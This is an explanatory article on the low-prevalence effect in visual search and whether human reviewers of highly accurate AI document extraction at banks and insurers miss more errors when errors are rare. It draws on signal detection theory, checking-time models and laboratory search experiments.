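# The low-prevalence effect and human review of highly accurate document extraction

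## The review task and the question

The low-prevalence effect is a finding from the psychology of visual search that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare than when they are common. Because the effect concerns the share missed and not the number, a searcher can miss only a few targets and still show it strongly. In a 2005 experiment with artificial pictures, volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists have also studied the effect in working radiologists and airport screeners.

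Office work now includes a similar task. Banks, insurers and public agencies use software to copy data out of documents, and they pay people to check the results. If the software gets 98 or 99 percent of the values right, only one or two in every hundred are wrong. Do the people checking miss a larger share of the errors because errors are so rare?

A direct test would be to give people extracted data to check, vary the share of errors between 1 and 50 percent, and count the errors they miss. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the answer has to come from related evidence. How well that evidence applies depends on the details of the review task.

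### The job

Banks must establish who their customers are and where their money comes from, a duty called "know your customer". *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how software at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, handles the payslips and accounts that customers send in. The software straightens and cleans the scan, turns the picture into text and picks out the relevant pages. A vision-language model (an AI model that takes images as well as text) then fills in a form. The payslip form has five entries: currency, net pay, month, year and commission. The model can attach a short remark where a value looks ambiguous. An analyst confirms or corrects every value before the bank acts on it. Regulation requires this step, according to Han and colleagues, so better software alone does not remove it.

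The analyst's work is repetitive. If the form gives net pay as 3,412.50, the analyst finds net pay on the scan, checks that the two figures match and approves the entry. The analyst then does the same for the month and the year. For an identity document, the analyst would repeat these steps for the name, date of birth, document number and expiry date.

In document extraction, software reads a document and returns chosen pieces of data, called fields. A reviewer then looks for extraction errors. Prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain an error. A miss is a wrong value that the reviewer accepts, and a false alarm is a correct value that the reviewer marks as wrong. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the total number of errors in the inspected items.

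The miss rate is easily confused with the error rate of the finished file. If 15 of 1,000 fields are wrong (a prevalence of 1.5 percent), a reviewer who corrects 12 and passes 3 has a miss rate of 20 percent, yet 99.7 percent of the values in the finished file are right. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would have a miss rate of 100 percent, but the file would still be 98.5 percent right. A manager who looks only at the quality of the finished file could have trouble telling these two reviewers apart.

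Extraction errors come in several kinds, some harder to see than others. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) give examples in *UNIKIE-BENCH*, a test of 15 models on documents such as receipts, forms and contracts. One model read a tax amount of 2.32 as 4.32. Another took an address from the wrong line nearby. A model put the net total where the gross amount belonged, and one supplied an address that appeared nowhere on the page. Comparing the value with the right spot on the image would expose any of these errors. But a reviewer who only checks that the number appears somewhere on the page will find the net total and approve it as the gross amount.

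Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, also from OCBC, found that the models' stated confidence is a poor guide to which values a person needs to check. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.55 and 0.74 at separating right values from wrong ones in three public document sets. Adding outside checks, such as whether the value sits where that field usually sits and whether a second model agrees, raised the score above 0.9. With those checks, the bank's system could approve 49 to 72 percent of fields without a person, but only by accepting up to 10 percent errors among them, far more than the 1 or 2 percent at issue here. Jin and colleagues report that manual checking still dominates the cost of each document at most financial institutions. They explain that firms keep paying for it because one transposed amount or misread account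 number is a serious financial and compliance error, whereas sending a correct value to a person takes only a little time.

### What "98 to 99 percent accurate" means

The percentage could refer to characters, fields or whole documents, and the differences are large. If software gets 99 percent of characters right and its mistakes are independent, about 10 percent of ten-character passport numbers will contain a wrong character. A whole document is correct only if every field in it is correct.

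Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) at the insurer John Hancock show the gap on a real system in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested eleven systems on 750 synthetic bank cheques, with four fields to extract from each. The best system scored 0.985 on F1, which combines the share of reported values that are right with the share of wanted values the system found. It got all four fields right on 88.9 percent of the cheques, so roughly one cheque in nine contained an error. It scored 1.000 for the bank (which had only three possible answers), 0.992 for the amount, 0.960 for the date and 0.935 for the payee. These four scores average 0.972, below the overall 0.985.

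The choice of documents matters at least as much. *Hybrid OCR-LLM Framework for Enterprise-Scale Document Information Extraction Under Copy-heavy Task* (Wang and Shen, 2025) reports F1 scores of 0.997 to 0.999 on easy documents, which were clean images of computer-generated lists of names and identity numbers. On the OCBC documents, which were real scans, the best set-up got 96.92 percent of payslip fields right and 83.95 percent of the fields in financial statements, which can run to 80 pages. The payslip figure amounts to six errors in a small sample of 195 values, five from each of 39 payslips.

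Ji and colleagues found a still wider spread, with their best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scoring from 54 out of 100 on commercial documents to 92 on nutrition labels. They counted a field as wrong if a single character was off. Newer models still make mistakes on some documents. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the best of 18 systems got 61 of 100 documents entirely right. This figure calls for caution because the researchers work for a company that sells extraction software. They also made the documents harder until most systems failed, so the result is no guide to accuracy on an ordinary payslip.

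A system can also be accurate on one set of documents and much less accurate on a similar set. The runner-up in the John Hancock test scored 0.983 on the original cheques and 0.593 on 400 Indian-style cheques from another source. It gave the date as 06/05/2024 on all 400, apparently because every cheque in its training data carried the year 2024. A reviewer who received such a batch would see many errors in a short time, which are much easier to notice than occasional ones.

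The largest recent comparison comes from outside banking. Jansen, Liebenow and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction by generative artificial intelligence*, had eight language models extract 312,329 data points from 2,179 psychology studies and compared them with values that human researchers had extracted for 22 published reviews. The models' accuracy was excellent on 12 percent of the 186 variables and unacceptable, by every measure used, on 20 percent. Accuracy varied most between variables and least between models. According to IPN, the German institute that led the work, accuracy was higher where the researchers had clearly defined what they wanted and the article stated it unambiguously.

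In *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 commentary on that study, the psychologist Macnamara describes the result as a trade of accuracy for speed. Together, the models took less than an hour to do work that would have taken a human coder more than 6,500 hours. She adds that the models look less accurate than people only if we assume the people were right, a caveat that applies to most figures of this kind. Research articles differ greatly from payslips, so the percentages should not be applied to payslips. The ranking of causes seems more likely to hold, since the bank and insurance figures also vary widely by field and document.

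A figure of 98 to 99 percent of fields is therefore believable for short, standard documents with a layout the software handles well. But that figure is an average. On the John Hancock cheques, a reviewer would almost never see a wrong bank but would see a wrong payee perhaps once in every fifteen cheques. It matters whether people adjust to the overall error rate or learn a separate rate for each field. If they learn separate rates, misses should be concentrated in the fields that the software nearly always gets right.

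### The worry in banking

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (June 2026) collects warnings that people who review very reliable AI systems stop noticing mistakes. "Our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error," Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business told the paper. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, said the output now looks so good that people might not check it as they should.

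The article draws on Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 US bank professionals, many of them directors or executives. When asked which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, 34 percent chose automation bias, defined in the survey as reviewers deferring to algorithmic outputs instead of using their own judgment. Misaligned incentives came second with 27 percent, followed by a skills gap and unauthorised use of AI. When asked which AI decision-support tool carried the most risk, respondents most often answered that all carried equal risk. Among the specific tools, "document intelligence", which includes extraction, ranked highest with 28 percent.

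Respondents had to pick one worry from four, so these numbers measure concern, not how many errors reviewers miss. Wolters Kluwer also sells compliance products to banks, so it has some commercial interest in the subject. The survey does show that people responsible for these systems take the problem seriously, which is a reason to find out whether they have identified it correctly.

### Rarity, fatigue and trust

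Hall's explanation in American Banker combines three possible causes of missed errors: errors are scarce, the work is boring, and reviewers may stop paying attention when the system has been right every day. Each could raise the miss rate on its own, and researchers have a separate name for each.

The low-prevalence effect concerns rarity, while the vigilance decrement concerns time on task, with detection getting worse the longer someone monitors. Automation complacency concerns trust. Macnamara defines it as relying on an automated system without adequately evaluating its performance, and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which people favour information from a machine over a human expert's even when the machine is less accurate. Other writers separate these ideas less strictly. The US health research agency AHRQ, for example, combines rarity, time and trust in a single entry. It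 defines automation complacency as poor monitoring of automated systems and attributes it to clinicians growing less vigilant over time when errors are rare, which it calls vigilance decrement.

Merging rarity and trust is understandable because they occur together in a review queue. Software that gets 99 percent of fields right leaves errors in only 1 percent of them, and that accuracy also gives the reviewer a reason to trust the software. If a firm upgrades its software and its reviewers then miss a larger share of the remaining errors, the firm cannot tell from this whether rarity or trust is to blame. The remaining errors may also be harder to see. Separating the causes requires a study that varies rarity and trust independently and uses errors of equal difficulty throughout.

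| Explanation | What to vary | What to hold fixed | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-prevalence effect | Share of values that are wrong | Time on task; what reviewers believe about the source | Higher miss rate when errors are rare, even if reviewers think a person typed the values |
| Vigilance decrement | Time since the last break | Error rate; believed source | Miss rate climbs during the session and falls after a rest |
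| Automation complacency | Believed source: trusted software or an unknown typist | Error rate; time on task | Higher miss rate, and fewer looks at the document, when reviewers credit the software |

Reviewers need some time to discover that errors are rare, so the low-prevalence effect could also grow over the first part of a session and be mistaken for fatigue. A break would help to separate the two. A rested reviewer who still expects few errors should keep missing them if rarity is the cause, but should catch more of them if fatigue is. Records of where reviewers look would help to identify the effect of trust, since someone who never opens the scan has a different problem from someone who looks at the wrong digit and accepts it.

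All of these causes may well operate at once in a real office. How much each contributes matters because the remedies differ. Shorter shifts make sense against fatigue, but if reviewers miss errors mainly because errors are rare, a fresh reviewer will miss nearly as many as a tired one.

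## What theory predicts when errors are rare

Psychologists have one theory of how people judge a value they are looking at and another of how they decide to stop looking. Both predict a low-prevalence effect. A mathematical model from 2026 also implies that some misses may be worth accepting because checking takes time.

### Judging a single value

Signal detection theory describes how people decide when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the software has read net pay as 3,412.50, but the scan is blurred and the 1 might be a 7. The reviewer compares the value with the scan and gets some impression of mismatch, which the theory treats as a number, x. Wrong values produce a higher x on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap because some right values look odd on a poor scan and some wrong values look fine. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and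 signal detection perspectives*, explain that such a decision depends on the evidence, how common each category is, and how bad each outcome would be.

In the standard version of the theory, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both groups. The curve for right values is centred at 0, and the curve for wrong values is centred at d', the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer sets a cut-off, k, and reports an error whenever x is above it. The decision criterion, c, is how far k lies above the midpoint between the two centres, so c = k − d'/2. At c = 0 the reviewer has no bias for or against reporting an error, and a higher c means fewer reports.

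Nobody can observe x directly. Researchers work out both quantities from the hit rate H (the share of errors that the reviewer reports) and the false alarm rate F (the share of right values that the reviewer challenges):

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it.

The best place for the cut-off depends on the likelihood ratio, L(x), which is how many times more likely the impression x is if the value is wrong than if it is right. Let p be the prevalence of errors, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. A reviewer who wants the lowest expected cost should report an error when

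L(x) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

When errors are rare, the first bracket is large, so reporting an error is worthwhile only if the reviewer has strong evidence. For the two bell curves, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by d'.

The following table gives the results for a reviewer with d' = 3, a fairly high sensitivity chosen for illustration.

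| Share of values wrong | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Required likelihood ratio | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | Equal | 9 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 2% | Equal | 49 | 42% | 0.3% |
| 1% | Equal | 99 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99 times | 1 | 7% | 7% |

The reviewer's eyesight and care are the same in every row. When the error rate falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate rises from 7 to 51 percent only because the best cut-off has moved.

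### Bias, or the wrong costs?

If a false alarm were as harmful as a miss, a reviewer who missed half the errors would be doing the job well. In 1,000 fields with 10 errors, a reviewer using the best cut-off would pass about five errors and raise one false alarm. A reviewer using the cut-off that suits a 50 percent error rate would pass fewer than one error but raise 66 false alarms, doing about ten times as much harm overall.

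Jin and colleagues explained that a miss costs a bank far more than a false alarm. If a miss costs 99 times as much, the required likelihood ratio falls back to 1 and the miss rate to 7 percent. The 66 false alarms are then worth accepting, because the total cost, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 99, is about 132, compared with about 509 for the reviewer who keeps the stricter cut-off.

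The criterion alone cannot show whether the low-prevalence effect is a bias or a sensible response to costs that somebody has set wrongly, because prevalence and costs enter the formula only as a product. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons and found a large shift in criterion with no reliable change in sensitivity. Sensible people who think misses and false alarms are equally bad would produce that pattern, but so would people who had simply got into the habit of answering no.

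A better test is to change the stakes and see whether people adjust. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) suggests that they do, at least partly, since rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect in its experiments. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people collecting items from a display preferred the most valuable ones even when these were rare. That experiment is weaker evidence about reviewers, because collecting items is a different task from deciding whether anything is there.

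In an office, a reviewer's mistakes may have different consequences for the reviewer than for the bank. A false alarm holds up the queue the same day, and a supervisor may notice. A miss may surface months later in another department, or never. A reviewer could respond sensibly to those incentives and still miss far more errors than the bank would want. If so, the bank could reduce misses by changing what reviewers are held accountable for, but this would help less if the effect is a habit that people cannot control.

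The example also depends heavily on d'. With d' = 5, the same calculation gives a miss rate of 0.6 percent when half the values are wrong and about 6 percent when 1 percent are wrong. The miss rate still rises ninefold, but reviewers catch most errors. A clearly printed date or amount is probably easy to check for anyone who looks at it, so a shift in the criterion should matter most for faint scans, handwriting and ambiguous labels. If reviewers miss many errors on clean documents, it seems more likely that they failed to look than that their criterion shifted.

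### Deciding when to stop looking

A search usually involves many judgements. A baggage screener inspects one object after another and must at some point decide that the bag is clear. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence affects both the criterion for each inspected item, which works as described above, and a separate quitting threshold, the point at which the searcher stops and reports no target.

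Wolfe and Van Wert analyzed response times as well as errors. When they changed the prevalence, the observers' criterion changed, and so did the time observers took to say that nothing was there. Sensitivity and the time observers took to report a target did not change. A single overall criterion could explain the change in errors, but Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that it could not explain the whole pattern, because when targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting a target and also stopped searching sooner.

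The effects of the two settings compound. Suppose a reviewer compares 80 percent of the fields with the document and recognises 90 percent of the errors in those fields. The reviewer then catches 72 percent of all errors and misses 28 percent. If rarity lowers these figures to 60 and 80 percent, the miss rate rises to 52 percent, although neither change looks large by itself.

In models of this kind, the quitting threshold usually adjusts with experience. Each correct "nothing here" lowers it slightly, so the next search ends a little earlier, and each discovered miss raises it by a larger step. When targets are rare, a searcher makes many correct rejections and has few misses to discover. For office reviewers, the threshold may rise even less often, because they often never learn about the errors they passed. But they do not usually get confirmation of their correct approvals either, so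 it is hard to say how far their threshold would drift.

Eye tracking can show which of the two settings led to a miss. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) classifies a miss as a search error if the person never looked directly at the target, and as an identification error if they looked at it but did not report it.

The quitting threshold cannot be the whole explanation, however. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, studied people watching a continuously changing display, a task with no separate searches to quit. They attribute the effect there to an activation threshold, which is how strongly an item must resemble the target before people look at it more closely. A reviewer with a continuous queue of fields may be in a similar position, glancing at each value and stopping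 only when something stands out. If so, the reviewer would not look more closely at a wrong date that seems plausible.

### How much checking is worth the time

Wolfe and Van Wert's account describes what people do. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks how long a person ought to check, given that checking takes time and missed errors cost time later. The model concerns a worker who receives a draft from an AI system and looks for a defect in it. It uses these quantities:

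- q is the probability that the draft contains a defect.
- V is the number of minutes the worker spends checking.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect that is there.
- R is the number of minutes needed to repair a defect once found.
- C is the number of minutes an undetected defect costs later, often at someone else's expense. Lijo writes this as c, but a capital avoids confusion with the decision criterion.

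The chance of finding a defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). This formula comes from classical search theory and describes a steady search with no good idea of where to look. The first minutes find the most, and each further minute finds less. The worker should therefore stop when another minute of checking saves less than a minute of later trouble. Setting the two equal gives the best checking time:

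V* = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (C − R)

The break-even error rate is q†. When the probability that a draft contains a defect is below q†, checking saves too little to justify the time it takes, so the best checking time is zero. Above q†, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold drop in the software's error rate shortens it by the same number of minutes.

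In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average (κ = 5), repairing it takes ten (R = 10), and letting it through loses ten hours (C = 600). The break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. The formulas then give these results.

| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Share of defects missed | Defects let through per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.4 minutes | 1.7% | 8.5 |
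| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 5 |

Lijo emphasises the last column. As long as checking is worthwhile, a better machine saves time but leaves the number of escaped defects unchanged. The third column bears more directly on the low-prevalence effect. The share of defects missed equals q†/q, so it rises steadily as defects become rarer, even for a perfectly rational worker who knows the true error rate. In this model, managing time well produces a strong low-prevalence effect.

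Whether a bank should accept that conclusion depends on the parameter values. Finding an error on a five-entry payslip might take half a minute on average. With κ = 0.5 and the other values as before, the break-even rate drops below 0.1 percent. If 1 percent of payslips contained an error, the best checking time would be about 74 seconds, and the reviewer would miss only 8.5 percent of the errors. But if the reviewer acted as though an escaped error cost one hour instead of ten, the break-even rate would rise to 1 percent, and by that reckoning the reviewer should not check these payslips at all. As with the criterion, a mistaken idea of the costs could produce a very high miss rate without any lapse of attention.

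The model also covers reviewers who overrate the machine by a factor of m, believing the error rate is q/m when it is really q. If both an over-trusting worker and a well-informed one would still do some checking, the over-trusting worker lets through m times as many defects. The total loss per draft, including later trouble, is κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes. In Lijo's example with 10 percent of drafts defective, a worker who thinks the rate is 1 percent saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall. Underrating the machine by the same factor loses only about seven minutes.

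When errors are this rare, over-trust can waste much less time. If 2 percent of drafts are defective but the worker believes only 0.2 percent are, the worker stops checking and misses every defect. This loses only about 2.5 minutes per draft compared with a well-informed worker, who would spend just over four minutes checking each draft and still miss 42 percent of the defects. These figures again assume that each missed defect wastes ten hours. The loss would be far greater if a missed defect could lead to a fine.

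In this model, only the error rate a reviewer expects affects how long they check, so rarity and trust both act by changing that expectation. A reviewer who correctly believes that 1 percent of drafts are wrong behaves the same as one who believes it mistakenly. The model also assumes that people check a machine's work and a person's work in the same way when they expect the same number of errors. Experiments that would separate the low-prevalence effect from automation complacency test that assumption.

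Lijo lists the assumptions behind the formulas:

- Each draft has at most one defect that matters.
- The chance of finding it follows the formula above.
- Repairs introduce no new defects.
- The worker minimises total expected minutes, including those that fall on other people.
- The worker decides on a checking time in advance and uses all of it.

The model also leaves out false alarms. Some of its results still hold when Lijo relaxes the assumptions. With two other detection curves, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, but over-trust made the work both faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, and never made it slower or better. If the worker stops at the first defect, slightly fewer defects escape as the error rate rises (0.84 percent of drafts at an error rate of 2 percent, and 0.60 percent at 30 percent).

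The second assumption is the doubtful one for document extraction. A payslip has five entries, and a reviewer who has compared all five is finished, whereas a search with no natural end always leaves something to find. Lijo observed this limit when testing the model on an AI reviewer, which caught every planted error once it had checked every line. The formula probably fits an 80-page financial statement better than a payslip.

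The fourth assumption may not hold for people either. Hunt, Nowakowska and colleagues (2023), in *Excessive Searching in Visual Search*, had participants look for a tilted line among hundreds of others and varied how easily they could find it. An efficient searcher would give up sooner when the target, if present, would have been easy to spot. They measured this ease by how much accuracy fell when the display lasted only a fifth of a second, and found no relationship between that and how long people searched before giving up. Lijo's formula is thus better for judging reviewers than for predicting their behavior. To judge reviewers with it, a firm must still know its error rate, and in his example it would take 352 clean audits to show that the rate was below break-even.

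### What counts as one search?

All of these calculations depend on prevalence, which in document review depends on what counts as one search. An airport screener inspects a bag and gives one answer about it, so prevalence is the share of bags that contain a threat. A document reviewer might treat each field as a separate search, or the whole document as one search and the fields as the items in it.

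If each field has a probability a of being right, and errors are independent, a document with n fields has a probability of 1 − a^n of containing at least one error. For a 30-field document, that probability is 26 percent at 99 percent accuracy and 45 percent at 98 percent accuracy, so errors would not be rare for a reviewer who checks whole documents. Caruso and colleagues counted a prevalence of 1 to 30 percent as low and 40 to 60 percent as medium, which would make 45 percent a medium prevalence. Most of their low-prevalence experiments used 2 to 5 percent. For a payslip with five fields, the same two accuracy levels would give document error rates of about 5 and 10 percent.

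Prevalence differs greatly depending on whether it is counted per picture or per item, and laboratory experiments count it per picture. Suppose every picture in an experiment has 20 items and half the pictures contain one target. Psychologists would call this 50 percent prevalence, and volunteers usually find most targets at that level, yet only one item in 40 is a target. A field error rate of 2.5 percent gives the same density of targets. At 1 percent prevalence with the same pictures, only one item in 2,000 would be a target. Software with 99 percent accuracy gets one field in 100 wrong, so its errors are 20 times as common as targets in that experiment.

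However, the independence assumption can fail badly. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (Shaffer, Doumbia and colleagues, 2018) reports errors from a malaria study in which two clerks separately typed in each paper form and a supervisor resolved the differences. At the Dioro site in Mali, 2.12 percent of the entered variables were wrong. Each of the 1,533 subjects had about 690 variables, so if errors were independent, almost every subject would have had at least one. Only 44 percent did, and they averaged about 33 errors each.

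Errors clustered much less at the two sites with the fewest errors in the same study. At Gambissara, in The Gambia, about 13 percent of subjects would have had an error if errors had been independent, and 8 percent did. At Madina Fall, in Senegal, the figures were 19 and 17 percent. Shaffer and colleagues do not give the cause, but one possible reason is that a badly filled-in form, or a clerk who loses their place, produces many errors at once, and that sites with few errors had few such episodes.

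Some apparent clustering comes from the way researchers count errors. *Human resource requirements for quality-assured electronic data capture* (Hoa, Sokun and colleagues, 2012), a study of tuberculosis registers, found that 2.1 percent of fields in Viet Nam were wrong but only 39 percent of records contained an error. With about 60 fields per record, independent errors would have affected 72 percent of records. But the computer calculated two more date fields from each day a clerk entered, so one wrong day counted as three errors. Affected records had 3.2 errors on average, and this triple counting could account for most or all of the clustering.

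Errors can also be spread across many records. In *Validation and psychometric properties of the commitment to hip protectors (C-HiP) index* (Korall, Godin and colleagues, 2017), volunteers typed in paper surveys twice, with an error rate of 1.02 percent. Nearly 84 percent of the surveys had at least one discrepancy, and 39 percent had exactly one. A field error rate of 1 or 2 percent can therefore mean errors in 84 percent of records in one office and 39 percent in another, depending on form length and clustering.

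These were all typing errors made by people, and extraction software may behave differently. The evidence on software from John Hancock's cheques is mixed. On the original cheques, the scores for the four fields multiply to 0.89, almost exactly the share of cheques that the best system got entirely right. Independent errors would produce roughly the same result. The repeated date on the Indian-style cheques was an extreme case of errors clustering across documents.

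Clustering can make documents with errors rare without changing the overall accuracy figure. In a batch of 100 documents with 30 fields each, a field error rate of 1 percent produces 30 errors. If the errors are independent, about 26 documents contain at least one. If they come in groups of ten, only three documents contain errors, and the reviewer sees long runs of correct documents, much like a baggage screener. However, each bad document then gives the reviewer ten chances to notice an error, and finding one might prompt a closer look at the rest. The errors most likely to be missed would be isolated ones in otherwise correct documents.

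Reviewers may not keep a separate expectation of errors for each field. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, had people alternate between two searches. One had a target in 10, 50 or 90 percent of displays, while the other always had one in 50 percent. The prevalence in the first search affected performance in the second when the two used the same items, but not when the items looked different. By analogy, a reviewer who almost never sees a wrong pay date might become less careful with other dates on the form, but not with names. This is a guess based on a short conference report about artificial displays, but it would be easy to test.

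The predicted miss rate depends heavily on whether the reviewer treats each field or the whole document as one search. With d' = 3 and misses and false alarms weighted equally, signal detection theory predicts a miss rate of 51 percent for fields at 1 percent prevalence. For documents, it predicts 12 percent if errors are independent and 37 percent if they are concentrated in three documents out of a hundred. The document figures are rough because sensitivity may differ between a whole document and a single field. Which unit applies may depend on the screen design. An analyst who must confirm every value separately, as at OCBC, makes many decisions in which errors are rare. Approving the whole form with one click is a single decision in which an error is more likely, but it gives the analyst far more opportunity to stop looking early.

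## Laboratory experiments on searching for rare targets

By the early 1980s, radiology researchers were asking whether a disease's rarity biases the doctors who look for it. Psychologists studying visual search began studying the question seriously after Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published *Rare items often missed in visual searches* in 2005.

### The original experiment

The volunteers in that experiment looked for tools among other everyday objects in pictures that resembled x-rays of luggage. They pressed one key for "present" and another for "absent", and learned after each answer whether they were right. As prevalence fell from 50 to 1 percent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent.

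The volunteers answered faster in the trials leading up to a miss and slowed down after it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner proposed that people were giving up in less time than it takes, on average, to find a tool. Wolfe and Van Wert later developed this idea into the quitting threshold.

At 1 percent prevalence, a volunteer judges about a hundred pictures for every target, so each person's miss rate depends on very few targets. Repeated studies have largely made up for this weakness. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, list studies that found the effect with letters, road hazards, moving displays, luggage and medical images. Researchers found it even when people looked for a horizontal line among vertical ones, which is a very easy search. Clean, legible scans may therefore not be enough to keep a reviewer from missing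 rare errors.

With more realistic pictures, people miss more targets at every prevalence. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which members of the public looked for guns and knives in luggage x-rays. They missed about 20 percent of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40 percent when 2 percent of the bags did. The miss rate doubled, while in the 2005 experiment it quadrupled, but the rise in percentage points was similar.

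### Did people see the targets they missed?

After answering "absent" hundreds of times in a row, a person might press that key out of habit and notice the target too late. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested this idea in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* by letting people correct an answer.

The 20 volunteers looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among grey, partly blurred photographs of toys, fruit and vegetables, clothing and birds. Each picture held between 3 and 18 objects. Each volunteer judged 1,400 pictures in about 80 minutes. A tool appeared in half of one set of 200 pictures, in 10 percent of another set of 200, and in 2 percent of the remaining 1,000. Each picture vanished as soon as the volunteer answered. Only ten of the volunteers could reverse their last answer, by pressing Escape during the next picture.

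| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed with the key, before corrections | Missed with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At 2 percent prevalence, people who had a key for correcting their answers corrected more than 60 percent of their misses. They did this without being told they were wrong, so they must have noticed the tool themselves. Volunteers without the key also seem to have noticed some of their mistakes, since they slowed down by about a sixth of a second after missing a rare tool. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that low prevalence causes errors of action more than errors of perception, and does not raise the miss rate when people can correct themselves.

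The data don't fully support the second half of that conclusion. Even after corrections, the miss rate was 4 percent for common tools and 10 percent for rare ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only ten people, and each saw just 20 tools in the low-prevalence pictures. With so little data, the test could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect.

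The experiment also shows a limit of signal detection theory. Its formulas for sensitivity and criterion use only key presses, so they treat someone who sees the hammer and hits the wrong key the same as someone who looks at the hammer and is not convinced. Fleck and Mitroff reported false alarm rates of 0.70, 0.22 and 0.06 percent for the volunteers without the correction key. Combined with the miss rates, these give a d' of about 3.7 at all three prevalence levels, while c rises from 0.59 to 0.99 to 1.37 as targets become rarer. These values are approximate because they are calculated from group averages. The standard interpretation of this pattern is that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target, but wrong key presses could also have contributed to it.

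To minimize expected loss, a person with this sensitivity would have to raise the criterion c by 1.04 when prevalence falls from 50 to 2 percent. This holds whatever the losses from misses and false alarms are, as long as they stay the same. The volunteers raised their criterion by 0.78, somewhat less than this, so it is hard to call the shift itself an overreaction to rarity.

### The case against hasty key presses

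In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe responded to Fleck and Mitroff with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They used realistic luggage images and found that the low-prevalence effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. A likely reason is that weapons are hard to recognise among overlapping shapes, so people often don't notice them and therefore can't correct the miss.

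In the first of Becker and colleagues' experiments on moving displays, 193 people searched for a T or an L among similar shapes, with a target in either 10 or 40 percent of displays. Some watched shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key only when they saw a target, so they had no "absent" key to press out of habit. Others searched still pictures that stayed up for six seconds whatever they pressed, so answering early saved no time. In both tasks, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, and the increase was similar.

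People can miss more targets at low prevalence without searching faster. In *No stone unturned* (2026), volunteers rotated virtual cubes to look for a T attached to one of the sides. They missed more targets at 10 percent prevalence than at 50 percent, yet took just as long to answer "absent". This task resembles the review of a long document, where the reviewer has to scroll and open pages to find the right figure. If the result carries over, a firm could not tell from review times whether its staff were missing more.

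Slowing people down may not help much either. Fleck and Mitroff discuss a study, published later in 2007, in which Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly. They slowed down but still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that the volunteers might simply have waited before starting to search, or been distracted by watching their own speed. Either is possible, but neither would explain the results with drifting shapes.

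Mind wandering may explain misses that rushing and pressing the wrong key do not. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets at 10 or 50 percent prevalence. As the title states, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If a shortage of targets makes the mind wander, rarity could cause many misses through boredom, which would make its effect harder to distinguish from that of fatigue.

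Hasty key presses probably contribute to the low-prevalence effect in fast, simple tasks, and contribute less elsewhere. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took less than three seconds per picture on average. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an x-ray, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that this kind of error mattered much in radiology. A reviewer who confirms one field at a time with a key press may work closer to the volunteers' pace. If the screen advances immediately and the reviewer can't go back, they could notice a wrong digit too late to correct it.

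### Rare kinds of target

All these experiments except the 2005 original used prevalence levels of 2 percent or more, because volunteers have limited patience. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this limit by using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage for forbidden items. The game supplied millions of searches, enough to measure how often players detected items that almost never appeared.

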